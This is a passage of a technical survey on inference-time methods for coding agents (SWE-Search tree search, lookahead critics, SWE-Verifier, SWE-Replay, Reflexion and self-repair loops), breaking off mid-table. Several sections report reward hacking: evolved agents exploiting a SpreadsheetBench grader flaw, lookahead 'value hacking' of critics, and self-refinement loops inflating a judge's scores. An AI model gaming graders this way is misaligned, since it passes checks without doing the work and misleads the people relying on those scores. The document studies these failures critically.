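Zeng and colleagues tested whether more validation runs help by scoring each candidate skill on its average over 16 runs instead of on a single run. The final score, averaged over 16 repetitions of the whole process, rose from 61.4% to 64.4%. With single runs, ordinary skills had got high scores by luck, and later candidates then struggled to beat those scores.

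Choosing the right skill from the proposed pool could help, but only a little. In a separate experiment with 100 skills and ten new tasks, choosing the best skill for each task after seeing the results raised the estimated success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. Most of that gain came from picking the highest of 100 noisy estimates, which would raise the rate even if all the skills were equally useful. Simulations of that case reached 58.4%, so only about 3.4 points of the 12.6-point gain reflect real differences between skills.

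Errors also accumulate when a system selects repeatedly. Validation scores appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points during evolution with two methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA. When Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated the same versions with eight runs per task, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, because the methods had selected versions that scored well by chance.

Noisy selection can still find a change that helps on most tasks, but such a change may exploit a flaw in the scoring. The released grader for SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, treated formulas as empty cells because it didn't recalculate them. Writing values instead of formulas added about 30 points, and all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano arrived at this change. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the flawed graders they had found across several benchmarks and rescored the same evolved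 agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

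## Choosing actions and pruning branches during the task: SWE-Search and one-step lookahead

Best-of-n runs every attempt to the end, including those that go wrong in the first few steps. Tree search and lookahead instead use the critic during the task, so they can redirect a failing attempt before it wastes more steps.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind used in its Go program AlphaGo, treats a task as a tree. Each node is a state, such as the project's code after certain edits together with the agent's log so far. Each branch is an action that leads to a new state. The search repeats four steps:

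1. Select a node to work on by following the branches with the highest selection scores.
2. Expand the node by having the policy propose a new action and executing it.
3. Evaluate the resulting state. Early versions played random moves to the end of the game, while later ones use a critic.
4. Update the average value and the number of visits for every node on the path back to the start.

The selection score is:

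score = Q + c × √(ln N_parent ÷ N_child)

Q is the branch's average value so far, N_child is the number of visits to the branch, and N_parent is the number of visits to its parent node. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried branches.

In the Django example, suppose branch A edits the ASCII validator immediately and has an average value of 0.6 after ten visits. Branch B first searches the code for other validators and has an average of 0.5 after two visits. With 12 visits to the parent and c = 1.4, the scores are:

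- A: 0.6 + 1.4 × √(2.485 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.30
- B: 0.5 + 1.4 × √(2.485 ÷ 2) ≈ 2.06

The search picks B because two visits are weak evidence that B is worse. If B's average stayed at 0.5, the search would visit it six times before returning to A, so one low evaluation doesn't permanently rule out a branch.

Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), from 2023, applied Monte Carlo tree search to language-model agents, using a model both to propose actions and to score states. In 2024, Koh and colleagues built web-browsing agents that used best-first search, a simpler method that expands the most promising state found so far.

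### How SWE-Search explores a repository

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall et al., 2024) applied Monte Carlo tree search to software issues. Its policy runs in a modified version of Moatless, an open-source coding agent with fixed action types such as searching, planning and editing. The search adjusts the selection score with a bonus for nodes near the start and a penalty for deep ones. It also abandons nodes after several low evaluations in a row. In the experiments, it could expand each node up to three times and run for up to 100 iterations.

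The critic is a judge called the value agent. Its input depends on the type of action and can include the issue, the relevant code, the agent's previous actions, all changes so far and the results of any tests the agent has run. It doesn't see the benchmark's hidden tests. It returns a score from −100 to 100 and a short explanation. With c set to 1.41, the term for rarely visited branches adds at most about 3 points to a branch's score in a search of 100 iterations, so it has little influence unless the system rescales the critic's scores.

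SWE-Search gives its critic separate prompts for evaluating searches, plans and edits. Before Antoniades and colleagues introduced these prompts, the critic gave low scores to useful preparatory steps, such as finding the right file.

When the search returns to a node to try another action, the critic's written explanations of earlier attempts guide the policy. Without this feedback, the policy often proposed nearly the same action again, so the search gained little from returning to a node. In one SymPy task, the agent edited the code, ran tests that passed, and declared the issue fixed. The critic gave a low score and explained that the tests missed some cases. On the next try, the agent wrote new tests, which failed, and then made further edits that resolved the issue.

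A search can produce up to five finished patches. Five instances of a model debate them over three rounds, and a final prompt picks one. When the candidates included a correct patch, this method selected it 84% of the time, compared with 73% when selecting by the critic's average scores. The debaters can also favor a patch for reasons other than correctness, as in an example from Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues' slides, *Inference-Time Scaling of Software Agents Via Search* (2025), where they agree on the one with the clearest comments and documentation.

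### Search compared with five independent runs

The table gives results on SWE-bench Lite.

| Policy | One ordinary run | SWE-Search, selected | SWE-Search, oracle | Five ordinary runs, oracle | Cost of search relative to one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% | 34.0% | not tested | 14.1× |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.0% | 17.0% | 22.3% | 17.0% | 5.3× |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% | 25.7% | 22.3% | 5.0× |
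| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% | 23.3% | 22.0% | 5.0× |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13.6% | 17.7% | 22.3% | 21.7% | 5.0× |

Search raised the selected score by about 5 points on average, a relative improvement of about 30% when each gain is divided by the original score, as is usual. Antoniades and colleagues report 23% because they divide each gain by the score with search.

Five ordinary runs are a better baseline than one because they cost about as much as a search. Search found a correct patch for an extra 5.3% of tasks over this baseline with GPT-4o mini and 3.4% with Qwen, but only 1.3% with DeepSeek and 0.6% with Llama. For DeepSeek and Llama, the five runs found nearly as many correct patches without a tree or a critic. GPT-4o has no such comparison because of the expense. Its search cost $576, compared with $41 for ordinary runs.

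More search eventually stops improving results. In their slides, Antoniades and colleagues attribute this plateau partly to the models' limited ability to generate distinct solutions, even with feedback.

### Environments that can't be restored

Tree search also has to return to earlier states. SWE-Search saves the code at each state as a Git commit and restores that commit when it returns to the state. This recovers the files but not other things the agent might have changed, such as a running server or a record in an external database.

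Coding agents usually work in Docker containers, which isolate a project and its software from the rest of the computer. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev et al., 2025) explains why saving a whole container is unreliable. The available tool may not preserve shared memory or communication between programs, and background processes may break when it restores them. Replaying all the agent's commands in a new container is slow if they include compiling code or running a long test suite. It can also produce a different state, because some commands depend on the time, random numbers or the order in which processes run.

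Zainullina and colleagues call an environment non-serializable if a system can't save and restore its state at an arbitrary point. They accept that restoring only files worked well enough for SWE-Search to improve scores, but they expect problems with timing-dependent bugs and with agents that use external systems.

### Scoring actions before running them

In one-step lookahead, the critic estimates the value of each of the policy's K candidate actions, meaning the expected final result if the agent takes that action and then continues as usual. Rejected actions never run, so the agent doesn't have to undo them, but the critic has to judge each command without seeing its output.

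Zainullina and colleagues combine this with best-of-n, ranking N complete attempts by the estimated value of their final action.

To train the critic, the researchers collected 6,500 issues with known fixes from 2,500 Python projects, leaving out the benchmark's test tasks. A Qwen2.5-72B policy attempted the issues, and tests determined which attempts succeeded. They fine-tuned the policy on selected successes, then repeated the process with the improved policy. This produced 80,000 successful and failed attempts, which they used to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the critic. The critic outputs a number after each of the agent's actions.

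The tests give a result only for the finished attempt, so the earlier actions also need training targets. Giving every action the final result is noisy, because a sensible search gets a 0 if a later edit fails. Using the critic's own estimate for the next action is less noisy but can repeat the critic's errors. Zainullina and colleagues blend the two with a method called TD(λ). Leaving out the discount for later rewards, the target is:

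target_t = (1 − λ) × Q_(t+1) + λ × target_(t+1)

Q_(t+1) is the critic's current estimate for the next action. Suppose the next action is the last one in a failed attempt, so its target is 0, but Q_(t+1) is 0.6. With λ = 0.7, the current action's target is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.18, so it still gets some credit. A λ of 0.7 worked better than either extreme.

The discount factor also affected the agent's behaviour. If success is worth less with every extra step, the critic gives higher scores to actions that finish the task quickly. Agents guided by such critics sometimes skipped important work, such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix. Discounting less made attempts longer and more successful.

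### What lookahead adds to selection

Most of the experiments used Verified-50, a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

| Method | Qwen-based policy | GPT-4o policy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| One attempt with lookahead (K = 4) | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Selection among five attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Selection among five attempts with lookahead | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Oracle selection among five attempts | 41.8% | 46.0% |
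| Oracle selection among five attempts with lookahead | 51.2% | 48.0% |

For GPT-4o, adding lookahead to selection raised the score from 34.0% to 40.0%, or from 17 tasks to 20. Zainullina and colleagues didn't repeat either GPT-4o experiment, so the three-task difference could be luck. Still, lookahead also helped the Qwen-based policy, whose results they averaged over repeated runs. The GPT-4o results are also notable because the critic's training data contained no GPT-4o attempts.

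Lookahead raised GPT-4o's single-attempt score by 7.2 points but its oracle score by only 2 points, or one task. It therefore mostly helped GPT-4o solve more reliably the tasks it could already solve sometimes. Lookahead raised the Qwen-based policy's oracle score by 9.4 points, so it also led that policy to solutions that five ordinary attempts had missed.

An "attempt" in this table can include more than one run. If the agent stopped without submitting a patch, for example because it had run out of room for its log, the system restarted it up to ten times. Restarting raised the Qwen-based policy's single-attempt score from 16.2% to 22.8% and took about 1.65 extra runs per task. It didn't change GPT-4o's score.

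The paper's main result is 40.8% on the full 500-task benchmark, using the Qwen-based policy with 15 attempts and eight candidates per action. The same policy had reached 44.1% on Verified-50 with only ten attempts and four candidates. The two scores may be consistent, because a score near 44% on 50 randomly chosen tasks has a standard error of about 7 points as an estimate for the whole benchmark.

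Increasing the number of candidates per action stopped helping at about eight. Lookahead also raised the critic's average scores for attempts that later failed, which Zainullina and colleagues call value hacking. Picking the highest of several estimates favours actions that the critic overrates, a problem that also affects action scores in robot control. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the critic on the misleading attempts that its guidance produces.

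### How small errors add up

Suppose only one branch can still lead to a correct patch, and at each step the critic has a 2% chance of discarding it. After 40 steps, the probability that the branch survives is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Raising that probability to 90% would require cutting the chance of discarding the branch to about 0.26% per step.

This calculation assumes errors are independent and the system can't recover from them. But an agent that skips a useful search can often run it later, and tree search can return to a branch with a low score. The calculation fits best when a system permanently deletes branches or executes actions it can't undo. Checking only a few important steps gives the critic fewer chances to overrule a good action, although the policy can still make mistakes on the unchecked steps.

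### SWE-VERIFIER: checking a few actions

*SWE-Verifier* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as a critic to decide which steps to check. The critic scores the policy's proposed action. If the score is above a threshold, the agent executes the action. Otherwise, the policy proposes alternatives and the critic chooses among them.

The researchers started from 500 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. At each step, they sampled five possible actions from weaker and stronger models, removed near-duplicates, and ran the rest. GPT-5.6 then scored each action given its output. The researchers trained the critic on about 30,000 of these labels to predict an action's outcome and score the action before it runs.

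Zou and colleagues compared several methods on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Costs are relative to running the policy once without a critic:

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7 | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Policy checks its own action at every step | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B checks every step | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
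| LLM-as-a-Verifier among three attempts | 75.9% | 3.50× | 74.3% | 4.19× |
| SWE-VERIFIER | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |
| Oracle selection among three attempts | 82.2% | 3.00× | 80.6% | 3.00× |

SWE-VERIFIER triggered alternative actions at only 3.4% of MiniMax's steps and 3.6% of DeepSeek's, about 1.5 steps per task. The costs exclude running the small critic, which scores every proposed action, so the true overhead is somewhat higher.

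The low cost is better established than the improvement in scores. MiniMax's gain of 1.7 points is close to the reported variation of 1.4 points in its baseline, and Zou and colleagues chose its threshold on 202 tasks from the same benchmark. DeepSeek's result is more convincing because its gain is about as large, its baseline varied by only 0.5 points, and they didn't tune a threshold separately for it.

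A version trained to output scores without written criteria raises further doubt about the size of the effect. It requested alternatives at only 0.45% of MiniMax's steps, roughly 100 times across all 500 tasks, yet MiniMax solved about seven more tasks with it than the baseline did. For those requests to explain the whole gain, about one in 14 would have had to turn a failed task into a success. This is possible, but some of the gain may be luck.

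Checking more often didn't reliably help. On the 202 tasks, the scores-only version reached 72.3% when it checked 0.47% of steps and 67.2% when it checked all of them, compared with 68.5% without a critic. Zou and colleagues suggest that training on clearly different actions may have left the critic poor at comparing the similar actions a single policy proposes.

Which steps the critic checks may matter more than how many. In preliminary single runs with MiniMax judging its own actions, checking only the final phase of a task scored 76.6%, while checking every fifth step scored 75.0%. Telling the policy that a critic would choose among its proposals, and asking it for varied options, lowered the score to about 70%. The agent changed how it worked, especially around when it moved from exploring the code to fixing it.

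In Zou and colleagues' main experiment, generating three candidates at every step at least doubled the cost, even with a critic they counted as free. Zainullina and colleagues expected extra candidates to add little to the cost, because long logs make input text the main expense and all the candidates share the same input. Better choices shorten attempts, which offsets part of the added cost. Zou and colleagues estimate that attempts would have to become 42% shorter to fully offset the cost of checking every step with a free critic, and the largest reduction they observed was 19%.

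### SWE-TRACE: pruning with a rubric

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a rubric for each issue. The rubric lists which files or functions should be relevant, what kind of edit to expect, and what a disciplined attempt looks like, including a reasonable number of steps. The critic learned to rank pairs of finished attempts under such rubrics. In some pairs only one attempt passed the tests, and in others a judge preferred one attempt's process.

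During a task, the critic scores each candidate action by evaluating the log as if that action came next. The system then adjusts the policy's probabilities:

adjusted probability ∝ policy's probability × exp(β × critic's score)

Suppose the policy assigns 70% probability to editing immediately and 30% to searching again, while the critic scores these actions 0.4 and 0.9. With β = 2, the probabilities become about 46% and 54%. The critic has no effect when β is 0, while a large β makes the action it scores highest almost certain to be chosen. The system can also discard all but the top B candidates. With B = 1, only one action runs at each step and the method becomes a form of lookahead.

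The critic learned from finished attempts but has to score unfinished ones during a task. A rubric may help, because the critic can use it to check whether the agent has opened the right file long before there is a patch. The rubric could also penalise an unusual but correct approach, as the checklists in Agentic Rubrics sometimes did.

Han and colleagues report higher success rates with less computation for SWE-TRACE as a whole, which also includes new training data and reinforcement learning. For the pruning step, they compare approximate costs. Running N complete attempts of T steps costs:

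N × T × (c_policy + c_environment) + N × c_final

Guided selection among K candidates costs:

T × (K × c_policy + K × c_critic + B × c_environment)

Here c_policy is the cost of proposing an action, c_critic of scoring it, c_environment of executing it and c_final of evaluating a finished attempt. Suppose c_policy is 1 unit, c_critic is 0.2, c_environment is 3 and c_final is negligible. Eight full attempts cost 32 units per step, while choosing among eight candidates and executing one costs 12.6. If execution costs only 0.1 units, the totals are 8.8 and 9.7, so pruning saves nothing. Pruning therefore helps most when commands are slow, such as compiling a large project, and less when the main cost is paying for a language model.

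### SWE-Replay: branching without a judge

*SWE-Replay* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) does not use a model to score intermediate steps. Ding and Zhang object that model judges can be poorly calibrated and that SWE-Search's prompts depend on fixed types of action, while many newer agents write their own shell commands. Their system makes one ordinary attempt and stores it. Each later attempt is equally likely to start from scratch or branch off from the middle of an earlier one.

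To choose a branching point, the system first discards attempts whose patches fail the project's regression tests. It then groups the remaining steps by which files the agent had already opened and gives some preference to rare groups. Within a group, it favours steps where the agent wrote more paragraphs of reasoning, on the theory that these are difficult decisions. Each extra paragraph multiplies a step's chance of selection by about 2.7.

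If the agent has changed only the project's files, the system restores the earlier state by applying the stored changes. If it has also installed a package or changed something else outside the project, the system reruns the original commands. Most cases therefore don't require rerunning commands, but when commands have unpredictable effects, rerunning them may not reproduce the same state.

Ding and Zhang compared ten attempts with SWE-Replay to ten made from scratch. Both methods used tests to select the final patch. The table gives results with mini-SWE-agent, a simple open-source coding agent:

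| Benchmark and policy | From scratch | SWE-Replay | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.0% | 60.2% | $1.52 → $1.32 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Devstral Small 2 | 62.2% | 63.2% | $1.53 → $1.36 |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro | 75.4% | 75.6% | $2.88 → $2.38 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Devstral Small 2 | 28.7% | 29.0% | $1.29 → $1.25 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, Devstral Small 2 | 31.0% | 38.0% | $1.22 → $1.11 |

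The savings on SWE-bench Verified are consistent, at 11% to 17%. Scores improve only slightly, except on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. The 0.2-point difference for Gemini 3 Pro is equivalent to one task.

Ding and Zhang also tested whether a judge would choose better branching points. On 50 tasks, the agent scored 54% when it branched at steps chosen by a judge, 56% at random steps and 60% at steps chosen by SWE-Replay's rules. These scores differ by only one to three tasks, so they don't establish that the judge was worse than random. But using the judge brought the total cost to $3.31 per task, compared with $1.52 for SWE-Replay's rules, because scoring the steps cost more than running the agent.

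## Reflection and self-debugging loops: from Reflexion to current coding agents

When SWE-Search returned to an earlier state, it gave the policy the critic's written explanation of what had gone wrong there. The same idea works without a search tree. After an agent fails a task, a model writes down why, and the agent tries again with that text in its context. The agent keeps the lesson only while the text stays in its context. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, treat revising the current program as ordinary problem solving. They call an agent self-evolving only if it keeps a change to itself that improves its later work.

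### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) splits the loop into four parts. The actor (the policy) writes a program, and an evaluator tests it. If the program fails, a self-reflection model explains the failure in a few sentences, and a memory stores the explanation for the actor to use in its next attempt. For programming tasks, the memory holds only one explanation at a time.

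Take a task modelled on the Django bug: write a function that accepts usernames made up only of letters and digits. The loop could run as follows:

1. The model writes tests from the task description, and the system keeps up to six that are valid code. One of them requires the function to reject `alice` followed by a line break.
2. The actor writes a function whose pattern ends in `$`.
3. The evaluator runs the tests, and the line-break test fails.
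4. The self-reflection model writes something like "`$` also matches just before a final line break, so I should use `\Z`."
5. The actor receives its old function, the test results and the explanation, and writes a new version. This version passes every test, so the loop stops and submits it.

The loop stops when the code passes the model's own tests, but these can be wrong in two ways. If no test includes a line break, the faulty function passes at once and the loop submits it. If a test wrongly requires the function to accept the line break, a correct function fails and is sent back for changes. Shinn and colleagues consider an undeserved failure less harmful than an undeserved pass, because the actor may identify the bad test and leave its code unchanged.

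They compared Reflexion with a single attempt by GPT-4 on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems, and on 40 hard problems from the LeetCode website:

| Benchmark | One attempt | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hardest problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode hard, Python | 7.5% | 15.0% |

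Unnecessary repairs are a more likely cause of the drop on MBPP in Python than false positives, the explanation Shinn and colleagues give. Of the MBPP programs that failed the model's own tests, 59% were correct, so the loop may often have asked the actor to fix working code. False positives, wrong programs that pass those tests, were more common on MBPP than on HumanEval (16.3% of passing programs compared with 1.4%). But a wrong program that passes on the first try would also have been wrong without the loop, so false positives can explain why the loop didn't raise the score, but not why the score fell.

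An experiment on the 50 Rust problems measured the effects of written reflections and tests separately. A single attempt scored 60%. Reflections without tests lowered the score to 52%, because the agent had no signal to stop and made harmful edits. Tests without reflections left it at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. Each eight-point difference is four problems, so this is suggestive at best. The loop also needs a capable model, since StarChat-beta, a small open model, scored 26% with and without it.

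Reflexion also worked in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. In one example, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, looked for the lamp in the wrong place and failed. In its reflection, it noted which desk the lamp was on, and on the next attempt it went there first. Over repeated attempts, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four attempts because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't useful.

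### Self-Debugging

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) puts more weight on execution and on having the model explain its code. The prompt contains a few worked examples of debugging. The model writes a program, the system runs it, and the model explains the code line by line and compares the explanation with the task. Programmers call this kind of explanation "rubber duck debugging", after the habit of explaining code to a toy duck until the mistake becomes obvious.

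In one example, a model had to write a database query for countries where English and French are official languages. Its query found countries where people speak both. When the model described the query clause by clause, the description did not include official status, so the model added that condition. The loop allows ten rounds, but most successful repairs finish within three.

Chen and colleagues ran the loop with and without test results:

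| Task and model | First attempt | Explanation only | Test results only | Test results and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Python translation, Codex | 80.4% | 83.9% | 91.6% | 92.5% |
| C++ to Python translation, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.0% | 80.6% | 80.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the test results, and explanations add little. The translation scores overstate what the loop could do on a new task, because the model sees all ten tests used to grade its program. On MBPP it sees only one of the three tests, so the gains of about eight points there are more realistic.

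Chen and colleagues also found that debugging could replace a lot of sampling. On the database queries, debugging a single program was as accurate as choosing among 16 without debugging, and choosing among eight and then debugging was more accurate than choosing among 32. These counts exclude the text the model generates to explain and revise the programs.

### Repair or a fresh start

A repair loop with several rounds makes several attempts at a problem, and a model also solves more problems when it simply starts again several times. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares repair with drawing the same total number of programs from scratch. The repair system draws some initial programs and runs them on the problem's full test suite. For each program that fails, the model writes one or more explanations, each with a repaired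 program. Either method solves a problem if any of its programs passes, so both scores are oracle scores.

With GPT-4 on APPS, a set of harder programming problems, ten initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the success rate of 22 fresh ones. Olausson and colleagues conclude that variety among the initial programs matters most, because it raises the chance that one of them is close to a correct solution. Comparing by number of programs somewhat favours repair, since the explanations also use tokens, but the overall trends were the same when they counted tokens instead.

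They then varied who wrote the feedback. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's mistakes on APPS, GPT-3.5's repairs beat both its own self-repair and fresh sampling at every budget, although, as with strong judges, GPT-4 could also have written the programs itself. Sixteen human participants also wrote feedback on 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with human feedback, compared with 33.3% with its own. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and seven of the humans' were obviously inaccurate. Finding the fault therefore seems to limit these loops more than fixing it does.

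Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction without outside feedback. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

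Earlier experiments had found gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on the same mathematics problems under that rule, but the score couldn't fall because the model could change only wrong answers. Other gains came from an unclear first prompt. On a task that requires text to include a list of concepts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. A clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without revision, and revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1%. Huang and colleagues also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a simple majority vote.

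The usual reply is that code is different because a computer can run it. A failing test gives the model new information, whereas a request to review an answer adds none and may lead the model to think the answer is wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a placebo-controlled study of small coding models that attributes the benefit to the counterexample a failing test provides, rather than to a second look at the problem. Chen and colleagues' results support this. On code translation, GPT-4 gained 13.1 points with test results and explanations, but only 0.7 with explanations alone.

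This is a better answer to Huang and colleagues than to Olausson and colleagues, whose loop did have test results. Fresh sampling can use the same tests to recognise a correct program, so repair has to get more from a failed test than the fact that the program is wrong. Tests the model writes itself are also weaker evidence, since they may contain the same mistakes as the code.

### Gains per round in 2026

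Newer models can repair simple programs reliably. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, gave seven models up to four rounds of repair on HumanEval and MBPP. After each failure, the model received its program and the error message. The table shows the share of MBPP problems that three of the models had solved by each round:

| Model | First attempt | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
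|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 70.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 86.4% | 89.5% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8% | 86.8% | 91.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |

All seven models improved on both benchmarks, and the first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of each gain. Models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45% of errors where the program ran but gave a wrong answer. The gains are probably larger than a developer would see on new code, because the error messages come from the same tests that decide the score. The loop also stops as soon as those tests pass, so the score can't fall, as with the stopping rule that Huang and colleagues criticised. Arimbur also compared repair with independent resampling and found that repair compares more favourably as models become more capable.

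Coding agents that work on whole projects already run tests and revise their code many times within one attempt. Another round then means another full attempt, and any written feedback has to add to what the agent learned by itself. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran mini-swe-agent for four rounds on 55 issues from SWE-bench Lite, using a Claude Sonnet model and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In later rounds, the agent received one of three things:

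- nothing about its previous attempt
- its previous patch
- its previous patch and a list of the target tests that still failed

They found no effect of this choice. The condition without feedback is close to repeated fresh sampling, so even knowing which of the benchmark's tests had failed gave no detectable advantage over making the same number of fresh attempts. With only 55 issues, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and a list of failed tests is less useful than a good diagnosis. But the result is consistent with SWE-Search's mostly small advantage over five ordinary runs.

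The gain per round also shrank toward zero, which would eventually happen with any feedback. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, V₀ is the quality of the first draft, and η_t is the expected gain in round t. Then:

η_1 + η_2 + … + η_T ≤ 1 − V₀

A draft that starts at 0.7 can gain at most 0.3 over all later rounds, so at most six rounds can add 0.05 each. The remaining issues are also the harder ones. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that their data show that gains level off but don't show why.

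### When repair breaks working code

Larger tasks have many requirements, so a repair can meet one and break another. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) reports on agents that built applications from scratch over three rounds, with a list of unmet requirements after each round. Most third rounds raised the score, with a median gain of 7.8 points. But when DeepSeek v4 Pro built a messaging application, its third round fixed profile editing and the documentation but broke user search, friend requests and message sending. The score fell from 80.9 to 66.0.

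Security can also get worse during repair. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) tracked security checks while models repaired infrastructure code, the files that configure servers and networks. A regression here is a previously passing check that fails after a repair. The regression rate was 22.8% in the first round, peaked at 29.5% in the third and was 20.8% in the fifth. Later rounds undid only 36.6% of the regressions. By the fourth round, further improvement had fallen below half a percentage point, while regressions continued to accumulate. A loop that checks only whether the original fault is gone would not detect these regressions.

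One protection is to repeat all earlier checks after every change. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) does this in its evaluation, which keeps testing behaviour that worked in earlier stages. Another is to keep the old versions. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that coding loops normally overwrite each draft with the next. If the system stored every version and let a critic choose among them, the loop would become best-of-n selection over its own drafts. An accurate critic would have preserved the messaging application's score of 80.9.

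### Retries triggered by the OpenHands critic

OpenHands' *Iterative Refinement with Critic Model Example* is an experimental script that uses the OpenHands critic to score an agent's work. If the score is below a threshold, the critic component generates a follow-up prompt, and the system sends it to the agent. This repeats until the score reaches the threshold or the agent has used its maximum number of iterations.

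In the example, the threshold is 0.7 and the maximum is three. The agent must build a tool that counts the words in a text file, with rules that are easy to overlook: a hyphenated word counts as one word, and numbers don't count. OpenHands chose a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a high threshold so that the first try would probably fall short. The script therefore demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often a retry improves the code.

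The agent continues from its existing files, so a score that is too low prompts it to change code that may already work, as a wrong test does in Reflexion. The script does not restore the earlier version if the new one scores lower. A score that is too high ends the loop early. Reassuring claims in the agent's log might also raise the score, as they may have done with R2E-Gym's critic.

### Overfitting an evaluator in a few rounds

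A loop can exploit a critic's mistakes with far fewer attempts than best-of-n, because the policy receives feedback on what the critic rewards. Suppose a judge gives too much credit for comments about edge cases, and 1% of a policy's programs contain such comments. Six independent samples would include one of these programs only about 6% of the time. In a loop, the judge's feedback on the first attempt can list the missing comments as a flaw, and the second attempt will probably include them, which raises the score without changing what the program does.

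Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, showed this effect with 23 college application essays written by people. One instance of a model judged each essay, giving written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another instance of the same model revised it. After five rounds, three human annotators scored each version using the same rubric as the judge. No annotator saw more than one version of the same essay.

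When GPT-3.5 was both author and judge, the judge and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the annotators', which fell in the last round. The two agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. For depth, detail and style, the annotators' scores stopped rising after one round or fell in the last few. Pan, He and colleagues suggest that the judge and the author misread the rubric in the same way because they are the same model.

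Several conditions changed the size of the gap:

- **Shared history:** The gap appeared when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant.
- **A judge without the history:** Another GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay alone, gave scores close to the annotators'. The inflated scores therefore came from taking part in the loop, since the model was the same.
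- **A stronger model:** GPT-4's scores were also too high, but the annotators' scores rose in the later rounds, so the two didn't move in opposite directions.

The experiment is small, and essay quality is more subjective than whether a program works. Pan, He and colleagues also always used the same model as judge and author, so they can't say whether using different models would help. The result with the separate judge suggests a simple precaution for coding loops, which is to score each version with a judge that hasn't seen the earlier rounds. That judge can still misunderstand the task in the same way as the author, so running the code on tests that the loop hasn't used remains a stronger check.

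## How accurately critics judge code and agent runs

Selection, search and revision all depend on a critic that distinguishes good work from bad. Researchers measure this ability in several ways, but a critic can do well on all the usual measures and still choose the wrong attempt.

### Two critics and ten attempts

Suppose critics X and Y score the same ten attempts at one task. Each score estimates the probability that the attempt is correct, and a critic accepts any attempt it scores at 0.5 or higher.

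| Attempt | Outcome | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| B | correct | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| C | correct | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| D | correct | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| E | wrong | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| F | wrong | 0.25 | 0.20 |
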